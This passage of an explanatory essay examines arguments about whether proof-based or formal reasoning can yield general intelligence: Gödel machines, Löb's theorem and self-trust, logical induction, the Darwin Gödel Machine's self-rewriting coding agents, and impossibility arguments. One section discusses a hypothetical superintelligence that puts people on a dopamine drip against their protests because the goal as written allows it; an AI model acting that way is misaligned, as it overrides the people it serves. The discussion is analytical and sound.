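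Schmidhuber accepts that such cases exist but regards them as pathological. He adds that a machine with a limited life only needs to reason about a limited number of events. In the example, it would be enough to prove that the search will not succeed before the machine's life ends. Such a proof exists, but the obvious one is a record of the whole search, and producing it would use up the time that the deletion was meant to save.

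Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending on how its underlying language model was trained. A proof would need axioms about the tasks the agent will meet and would have to derive how a very large neural network responds to them.

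Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which utility is higher and doesn't have to calculate either. Doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, may clearly be worth the moment it takes to install the change. He also imagines an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It should be able to prove that it must leave now, before working out the details of its route. These examples are plausible because the effects of each change are easy to describe. The effects of a new way of learning or forming concepts are much harder to describe, and AGI would presumably depend on improvements of that kind.

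People often adopt improvements they haven't proved, after trying them out. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if nobody can prove a rewrite is useful, people can't do much about it either. A Gödel machine can also run experiments, but it must then prove that the results justify the change.

Eight years after Chalmers remarked that nobody had built a Gödel machine, *Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) proposed one that would design hardware and software, but left even a proof-of-concept implementation to future work. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) lists the Gödel machine and AIXItl among agents that are extraordinarily intelligent but physically infeasible.

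### Löb's theorem and the problem of self-trust

A proof-based agent also has trouble trusting its own methods. Let □P stand for "the axioms prove P". It seems natural to accept □P → P for every statement P, since this only means that whatever the axioms prove is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that consistent axioms can't establish this in general:

If the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

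The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose that the axioms prove □P → P, and add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms do not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged set is consistent, since "P is false" can be added without contradiction exactly when the original axioms do not prove P. But only an inconsistent set can prove its own consistency. Adding "P is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, so the original axioms prove P.

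Löb's theorem can help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, both programs will find it, given enough time, and cooperate. The axioms prove this implication, written □P → P. By Löb's theorem they also prove P, so the programs cooperate.

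For an agent that wants to build a successor, the theorem is an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose that a parent agent has a goal G and acts only if its axioms prove that the action leads to G. It is considering a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove

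the successor does b → □(b leads to G).

Before it builds the successor, it must prove

the successor does b → b leads to G.

The missing step is □(b leads to G) → (b leads to G), for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove this for an action only if they also prove that the action leads to G. The parent therefore can't approve the successor by arguing that its proofs are reliable in general. It would have to prove in advance which actions lead to G, which would leave little reason to build a successor that is better at finding them.

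People often accept general grounds of this kind. The programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does. They trust it because they know how it chooses its moves. But a proof-based agent can't trust even an exact copy of itself in this way.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies the point to a machine considering a change to its own code, and notes that the machine can't even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound. One remedy is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. The parent can check each proof line by line, so it doesn't need to trust the successor in general, but every action has to wait for the parent.

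The obstacle affects only some of the Gödel machine's possible rewrites. If a new subroutine gives the same outputs sooner, the machine can prove that the two versions agree without assuming anything about the reliability of proofs. But a rewrite that installs a new searcher, which could act on proofs not yet found, does seem to require the assumption that proofs are reliable in general. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem remains true, because it covers only the rewrites for which the machine finds a proof. There may be few such proofs for the ambitious rewrites that an intelligence explosion would require.

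One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be a basic set of axioms. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ includes the assumption that whatever T₄ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. The process stops at T₀ because the series has no weaker set of axioms.

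The designer can start at a higher number but has to choose it in advance. The hundredfold gain in Chalmers's example takes 49 generations, so the first agent would need at least T₄₉. Each successor may find proofs faster, but it can prove fewer theorems. That loss may hardly matter for everyday decisions, which seldom depend on the assumptions it lacks. The fixed number of generations matters more, because the singularity argument depends on continued improvement.

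Another approach is to change the logic. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use standard logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent when the agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

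### Betting on unproved mathematics

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need to be certain that its successor is right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he did not show that they would approve their successors. Standard probability theory is also awkward for reasoning about proofs. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, for example, follows from the definition of pi, so the theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, even though a person who can't calculate the digit would sensibly give it a probability of one in ten.

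*Logical Induction* (2016) sets out a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner sets the share prices, which are its probabilities, and must buy or sell at those prices.

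Bad prices give traders a way to make money. Suppose the reasoner prices the ten possible values of the digit at 11 cents each. A trader can sell it one share of each for $1.10 in total. Exactly one will pay out $1, so the trader is certain to make 10 cents. Now suppose the reasoner offers 30 cents for a share of "the digit is 7" on each of many distant digits. A trader who sells it 100 of these shares collects $30 and, if about a tenth of the digits are 7s, pays out about $10.

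The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits in this market. "Efficient" means the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Limited risk" means the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, which excludes strategies such as doubling the stake after every loss. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must eventually stop overpricing the 7s. Its prices for distant digits should settle near 10 cents as long as no efficient rule predicts the digits better than chance. Mathematicians expect pi to behave this way but have not even proved that each digit occurs a tenth of the time.

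The criterion rules out unlimited profits, but a trader could still make a million dollars from the reasoner's early mistakes. The reasoner's prices can therefore be poor for a very long time.

A computable algorithm meets the criterion. On day n, it simulates the first n trading strategies in a list of all of them and looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A strategy that takes 100 bits to write down might be around number 10³⁰ on the list, so the algorithm would ignore it until about day 10³⁰. *Logical Induction* compares the method with Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction rather than with efficient practical techniques.

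The theory of logical induction shows that a reasoner can coherently trust itself. Garrabrant and colleagues report that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning and often recognise patterns among mathematical statements before they have proofs. Logical inductors have beliefs but take no actions. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results for agents that act by choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic methods as a partial way around Löb's obstacle, and concludes that limits of this kind constrain recursive self-improvement but don't rule it out. But an agent that relies on probabilities to trust itself no longer acts only on proof.

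### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Some writers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. The philosopher John Lucas made the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). They suppose that a machine F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can establish. Gödel's method produces a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, so they conclude that the mathematician is not equivalent to F or to any other such machine.

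The argument's weak point is the condition that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can normally prove this conditional statement too. To assert G, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to match the mathematician's own reasoning, the argument works only if mathematicians know that their own reasoning is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument.

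The history of logic gives little support to that assumption. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that it led to a contradiction. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940 and had to repair it after J. Barkley Rosser found a contradiction in it. Since leading logicians have been wrong about axioms they wrote down and studied, they can hardly be certain about everything they believe.

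Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected and that what matters is what mathematicians can establish in principle. But Löb's theorem applies even to an ideal mathematician. Anyone who accepts "whatever I can establish is true" as established can use ordinary logic to establish anything. Chalmers similarly objected to Penrose in 1995 that assuming one knows one's own reasoning is sound leads to contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. A mathematician who wants to stay consistent is therefore in much the same position as the parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem.

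The mathematician may also have good but inconclusive evidence that F is consistent, such as a long record without contradictions, and a machine can use the same kind of evidence. Gödel's theorem limits machines that assert only what they prove from fixed axioms, and it doesn't apply in the same way to machines that guess and sometimes make mistakes. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent.

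### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites itself, but replaces proof with testing. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent may change this program but not the language model.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement. The parent then adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes, and the most promising agents try 200 in total. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

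When choosing parents, the system favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 in the random draw. With nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as for an agent that solves only 20 percent and has no offspring. Weaker agents are therefore sometimes chosen. This mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

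Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the code changes in both runs. It also powered the agents during the SWE-bench tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them during the Polyglot tests. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

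| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most relevant comparison for an intelligence explosion is with a version in which the starting agent makes every change. In that version, the agents get better at programming, but the agent that modifies them does not. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, which leaves about 11 points for self-improvement in the strict sense. That figure is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, and because the full system's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for this version.

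The changes were the kind a good engineer might make. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best attempt. The final agent did about as well as the best independently checked open-source agent built by people, which scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 tasks.

Some of the gain is probably specific to the tasks that guided the search. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on those tasks but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 percent on both. The evidence that the gains transfer to other language models is mixed. The program evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, but the program evolved on Polyglot raised the model's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

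Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, has since rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Zhang and colleagues had chosen this version because all its tasks were supposed to be solvable, but OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests would affect the agents both before and after their changes, so they don't explain the whole gain, but they make the exact percentages hard to interpret.

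Testing does not provide the guarantee that Schmidhuber wanted. Only 51.3 percent of the rewrites in the SWE-bench run produced an agent that could still edit code. The archive kept earlier agents, so the run could continue after these failures, and Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits. They warn that if a benchmark misses an important property, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse. A Gödel machine has a related weakness, because its proofs are only as good as the utility function and axioms its designer wrote.

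The system is also less self-referential than Schmidhuber's, because it can't change its language model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and has improved in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

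The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants rather than by its own test score, which may poorly predict what they will achieve. This brings it closer to the original target theorem, which accounts for everything that would follow from a rewrite. However, it estimates that longer-term value from experience, without proving anything about it.

It is unclear how much such systems can improve. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their system would have kept improving in a longer run, and they expect the fixed language model to limit what the program around it can do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that improvement through testing will level off if a system's model of itself is too coarse to predict its behaviour. On this view, a system needs a model of how it makes errors and how it would respond to a change, which a complete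 copy of its own code does not provide.

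## Arguments that formal reasoning cannot amount to general intelligence

The main obstacle for the Gödel machine is that the proofs it needs are hard to find. Some critics make broader claims, for example that no learning algorithm is better than any other, or that nobody could train a human-like mind in a feasible amount of time. Most of these arguments start from a theorem, and their weak point is usually the step from the theorem to AGI, which needs further assumptions about our world, about what an AGI has to do, or about how people do it.

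### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. In their theorem, a problem is a function f that assigns a value to each point in a finite space. An algorithm looks for good values by examining one point at a time, and never examines the same point twice. For any two algorithms a and b,

Σ(f) P(d | f, m, a) = Σ(f) P(d | f, m, b)

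where d is a list of m values and P is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly that list in its first m steps. The sums cover every possible function and give each the same weight.

Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible problems. Whichever box an algorithm opens first, it finds a 1 in four of the eight. If it finds a 0, four problems remain, and each unopened box contains a 1 in two of them. Every algorithm therefore finds a 1 within two boxes in six of the eight problems. A clever rule for choosing the second box doesn't help, because the contents of the first box give no information about the others.

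Wolpert had published similar results for learning a year earlier. Of all binary sequences that begin with five 1s, half continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so across all of them a learner that predicts another 1 is right no more often than one that predicts a 0.

One argument against general-purpose intelligence is that no algorithm beats blind guessing on average, so a mind would have to be a collection of special methods for special problems. The argument assumes that the world is drawn uniformly from all possible problems. There are fewer than 2^(n−9) programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 500 n-bit sequences can be compressed by ten bits or more. A uniform draw would therefore almost always produce a world without usable patterns, where people couldn't learn anything either.

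Our world is highly structured. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model is better than the rest on an arbitrary one. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, and are thought to be easy to train on natural images for that reason. This built-in preference is called an inductive bias. Guerzhoy adds that if induction works, this is a contingent fact about the universe, so any argument that it must fail needs evidence about the universe.

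The theorem shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, but not how much. The bias could be as small as Solomonoff's preference for short programs, which takes one line to state, or as large as a library of ten thousand specialised methods. The theorem is therefore compatible with both the simple-core view and the accumulated-content view.

### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Solomonoff's bias gives excellent predictions, but no computer can calculate them. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a computable predictor could be simple and still almost as general. His predictors are programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and always return a guess at the next one. A predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

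Even so, every predictor fails completely on some sequence. One such sequence sets each bit to the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the bits before it, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits itself. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can choose whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

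Predictors with this power exist and need only slightly more than n bits. Legg describes one with a large number built in, the count of programs of at most n bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all the programs side by side until that many of them have produced enough bits, then predicts using the first one whose output matches the data. The complexity required by the theorem can therefore consist of one number that no short program could compute, which is very different from the skills and facts of the accumulated-content view.

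Legg's second theorem is that for any set of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a value of n beyond which the axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. The proof uses a program that searches for such a proof and prints the predictor if it finds one. This program has to contain the axioms, a search procedure and the number n, and even if n is a million, writing n down takes only about 20 bits. But the predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits, and a much shorter program cannot print it, so for large n the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000, the size of a 125-character message. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring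 rewards.

The possibility that a short program could acquire the necessary complexity from data does not refute the theorem itself. Legg measures the predictor's complexity before it receives any data and then lets it learn from any amount of the sequence, and there is still a sequence that it never learns to predict.

The reply is much stronger as an objection to the conclusion about AGI. A short predictor can learn any sequence that repeats one block of bits forever. If the block consists of a million random bits, the predictor ends up using a million bits of information that were not in its program. Legg also proved that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first one whose output matches those bits. It can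 fail only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute, and an intelligence in our world would seldom need to predict those.

This program is useless in practice, since after 100 bits it would need about 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. Legg notes that his first theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a predicted bit takes almost no computation. Every short, fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a program nearly as short and fast can generate, though that sequence is built to defeat that particular predictor. The theorem rules out a simple predictor that is guaranteed to learn every simple sequence, but a fairly short learning algorithm might still master the sequences we actually meet. Legg himself suggests that a more realistic theory would restrict both the predictors and the sources.

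### Why approximation does not remove the difficulty

Bayes' theorem is easy to apply to one coin, but real problems involve many uncertain quantities that depend on one another, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms. A Bayesian network represents these quantities as a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend only on the few variables that point to it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard.

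The difficulty arises because a network can encode the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Suppose fair coin flips set each of 100 variables, and a final variable is true when all the conditions hold. The probability that the final variable is true equals the share of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations that satisfy every condition. This probability is above zero exactly when a solution exists, so anyone who could always calculate it quickly could also quickly tell whether there is a solution.

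In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a probability, given some evidence, to within any fixed error below one half is also NP-hard. This is a very low standard, since the answer "one half" is never wrong by more than one half. To see why it is still hard to meet, suppose a fast method did so. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is above one half, the real probability can't be zero, so some solution makes the variable true. Otherwise the real probability can't be one, so some solution makes it false. We fix the variable accordingly and go on to the next. After 100 estimates, we have a full solution if there is one, and checking it is easy.

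These results show that the problem is hard for any method, including heuristics, though some people take them to show that a mind must rely on heuristics because exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable. A heuristic that always gave a decent estimate quickly would itself be a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Brains face the same limit if a computer could simulate them without an enormous slowdown.

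Heuristics cope by sometimes being wrong, or by working only on problems with a helpful structure, and a formal system can do the same. Exact calculation is fast when the connections in a network form a tree. When there is no evidence to account for, a computer can simulate the network 10,000 times and will usually get a probability right to within one percentage point. Simulation works less well when the evidence is rare. If a combination of symptoms occurs in one simulated patient in a billion, 10,000 simulations will almost certainly include no such patient. The theorems therefore rule out a reasoner that is fast and reliable on every network, but they don't favour human shortcuts over those a computer might use.

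### The proof that learning to be human is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply computational complexity theory to AGI. They argue that nobody can find a human-like machine by machine learning with realistic resources. They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, so they don't rule out such a machine in principle.

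They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D of situations and the behaviour people display in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

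P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described by n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might display in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/n², or one over any other fixed power of n. With 100-bit situations and two possible behaviours, one of them suitable, a program that is right 50.01 percent of the time would be good enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is also at least one over some fixed power of n.

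The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs, each paired with a single bit, and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts the bit perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

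Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. The first case would be true if the best program beat chance, and the second if none did. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations, however human it may seem in casual tests.

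Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the argument. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists had accepted for decades. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Human behaviour could be an easier special case, just as satisfying a list of logical conditions is NP-hard in general but easy when every condition involves only two variables.

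Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof implies that this task is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. By the same reasoning, separating bright images from dark ones would also be intractable, although it is trivial.

A defender might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Some cryptographic functions, for example, scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn them from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They use pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that saw the written steps might have a much easier task. Learning is impossible if the data leave out something essential, such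 as the secret key to a code, but a person without the key couldn't predict the result either.

This objection defeats the proof as a proof about AGI, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is feasible, as Guerzhoy makes clear. Still, children do learn much of their behaviour from a limited number of examples set by the people around them, and they would fail too if the distribution could be arbitrary. One can reply that children have a brain suited to the task, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The question is then whether engineers can find a suitable inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't address it.

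The conclusion about near-future systems has another gap. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that small cases may be solvable and argue that real situations are too large, but the theorem does not specify the size at which learning human behaviour becomes infeasible.

### A superintelligence that takes its instructions literally

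Some critics object to the design of a formal mind. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in 2014 that a familiar picture of a dangerous superintelligence is incoherent. In this picture, people tell a machine to make everyone happy, and it decides to put them all on a dopamine drip. They protest, and the machine understands why, but it goes ahead because it has reasoned that the drip satisfies the goal as written.

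Loosemore thought that this picture depends on a "doctrine of logical infallibility", under which the machine treats every conclusion of its reasoning engine as correct. But a superintelligent machine would know that fallible programmers wrote its goal, that its concepts are approximate and that its software may contain mistakes, so it would have to believe both that its conclusions could be wrong and that they couldn't. Loosemore added that a machine reasoning this rigidly would make foolish mistakes everywhere and would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

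He proposed that concepts and goals should consist of many weak constraints, none of them decisive. A plan to make someone happy might have to fit with what she says, what she has chosen before, how she behaves and hundreds of other signs. The drip fits one or two of them and conflicts with nearly all the rest. Such a system can also tolerate errors. If it uses 21 signs, each independently right 80 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in a thousand cases.

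That calculation assumes that the signs fail independently. This assumption may not hold for a powerful planner, which searches through a huge number of plans and may find one that satisfies most of the signs for the wrong reasons. Weak constraints make a concept more robust than a single rule would, but how much more depends on how hard the system searches for exceptions.

The charge of incoherence is also too strong. An agent can act on its best conclusion while giving that conclusion only a 90 percent chance of being right. People often do this, because waiting can also be a mistake. An agent can also doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. AIXI revises its beliefs about the world with every percept, but its goal of maximizing reward stays fixed. If its rewards measured dopamine, it could understand that people had wanted something else and still pursue dopamine. It would not be contradicting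 itself, although Loosemore would call it a bad design and few would disagree.

The proof-based Gödel machine is closer to his target, although its axioms can allow for faulty hardware or misleading evidence. But it can't conclude that its utility function was a mistake unless that function already requires it to defer to people.

Weak constraints can also be expressed mathematically. An agent can give each constraint a weight, add up the weights of the ones a plan violates, and choose the plan with the lowest total. A neural network combines its inputs in a broadly similar way. Loosemore's argument therefore counts against agents that reason from a few rigid definitions, but an agent specified by an equation could follow his advice.

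### Are minds too complex for mathematics?

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe go further and deny that any mathematics could capture a mind. They made the case in a 2022 book and restated it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and never settle into a fixed range of states. They place human beings and their natural and social environment in the second group. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind, they argue, no computer can do what a mind does.

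The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one time. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical gambler has as many losses as wins, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If every gambler starts with $100, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the typical gambler has about 52 cents.

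Machine learning normally assumes that the cases a system meets in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are not ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and past data aren't an adequate sample of the future. If they are right, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

There is indeed no guarantee, but that is far from showing that modelling is impossible. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the lack of ergodicity isn't enough to make a system impossible to model, and the argument needs a further premise about real systems.

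Landgrebe and Smith also answer an objection based on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their exact starting state, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

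The point about measurement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. The last point is much weaker. A living person is also a single course of events and can't predict an open environment either, so a machine that reproduced one person's thinking would already be an AGI.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, questions whether AGI requires a model of this kind. He finds that the book's argument depends on two claims: that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and that mathematics can't model such a system well enough to predict it.

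Rapaport answers the second claim by separating two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that doing so is logically impossible. The book's argument needs the second meaning, but its evidence supports only the first. That evidence is a review of existing methods and the opinions of eminent physicists who say that no mathematical revolution will come. Rapaport finds nothing in the book comparable to Turing's proof about halting. He also notes that the book bases its account of complex systems on the work of specialists who describe such systems as algorithmic.

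He answers the first claim by saying that an AGI has to behave intelligently but need not copy a brain. Every model leaves things out, which can be an advantage. A balloonist who tried to track every gas molecule would fly no better than one who knows the temperature and the wind. People also get by with incomplete models, even though they misunderstand puns, fail in emergencies and crash cars. A self-driving car would therefore be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Rapaport compares the book's argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon.

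Landgrebe and Smith's later paper doesn't close this gap. They concede that a simulation may be possible in principle, so their case depends on the claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models. Yet they also say that human brains are entirely physical and respond adequately to new situations without preparation. Evolution produced those brains without a mathematical model of them. It is hard to see why engineers would need one, unless training and testing cannot produce anything similar.

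Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the evidence from benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, in which an OpenAI audit found faults. They say that flawed tests don't prove their thesis, and that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination. They predict that continually renewed tests, with material kept out of training, will show that machines can't deal with sequences they have never encountered. This prediction can be checked, unlike the claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

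### Which minds the arguments would exclude

Only some of these arguments are specifically about formal reasoning. Legg's second theorem limits a designer who insists on proof that a predictor is powerful, just as Löb's theorem limits an agent that insists on proof that its successor is reliable. Loosemore's argument applies to systems that follow a few definitions literally. A program that relies on testing, or weighs many uncertain signs, avoids all three problems.

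The no-free-lunch theorems, Legg's first theorem and the hardness of Bayesian inference apply to every machine, and also to people if a computer could simulate a brain with a reasonable amount of computation. AIXI's incomputability is a similar limit, since people can't calculate its choices either. People have general intelligence by definition, so general intelligence can't require success on every possible problem or quick and accurate answers in every case. These results therefore can't show that AGI is impossible. They do rule out the machine described in the more extravagant accounts of mathematical superintelligence, which is simple, fast and guaranteed to succeed at everything.

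Van Rooij and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith, and Lucas and Penrose all want to rule out general intelligence in machines but not in people, so each must identify a relevant difference between the two. Lucas and Penrose suggest that mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent, which is doubtful. For van Rooij and colleagues, the difference could be the head start that evolution gave human learners, but their theorem doesn't rule out engineers supplying a substitute. Landgrebe and Smith point to the brain's ability to cope with new situations, but they have yet to identify a physical process behind it that no machine could have.

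## The record of AI built on logic

Researchers spent decades trying to build intelligence out of logic. Their projects show which difficulties arose in practice and how far heuristics overcame them. In the first direct comparison, heuristics performed worse.

### The Logic Theorist and Wang's program

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. The program searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon's wife and children and some graduate students carried out the first version's instructions by hand, without a computer.

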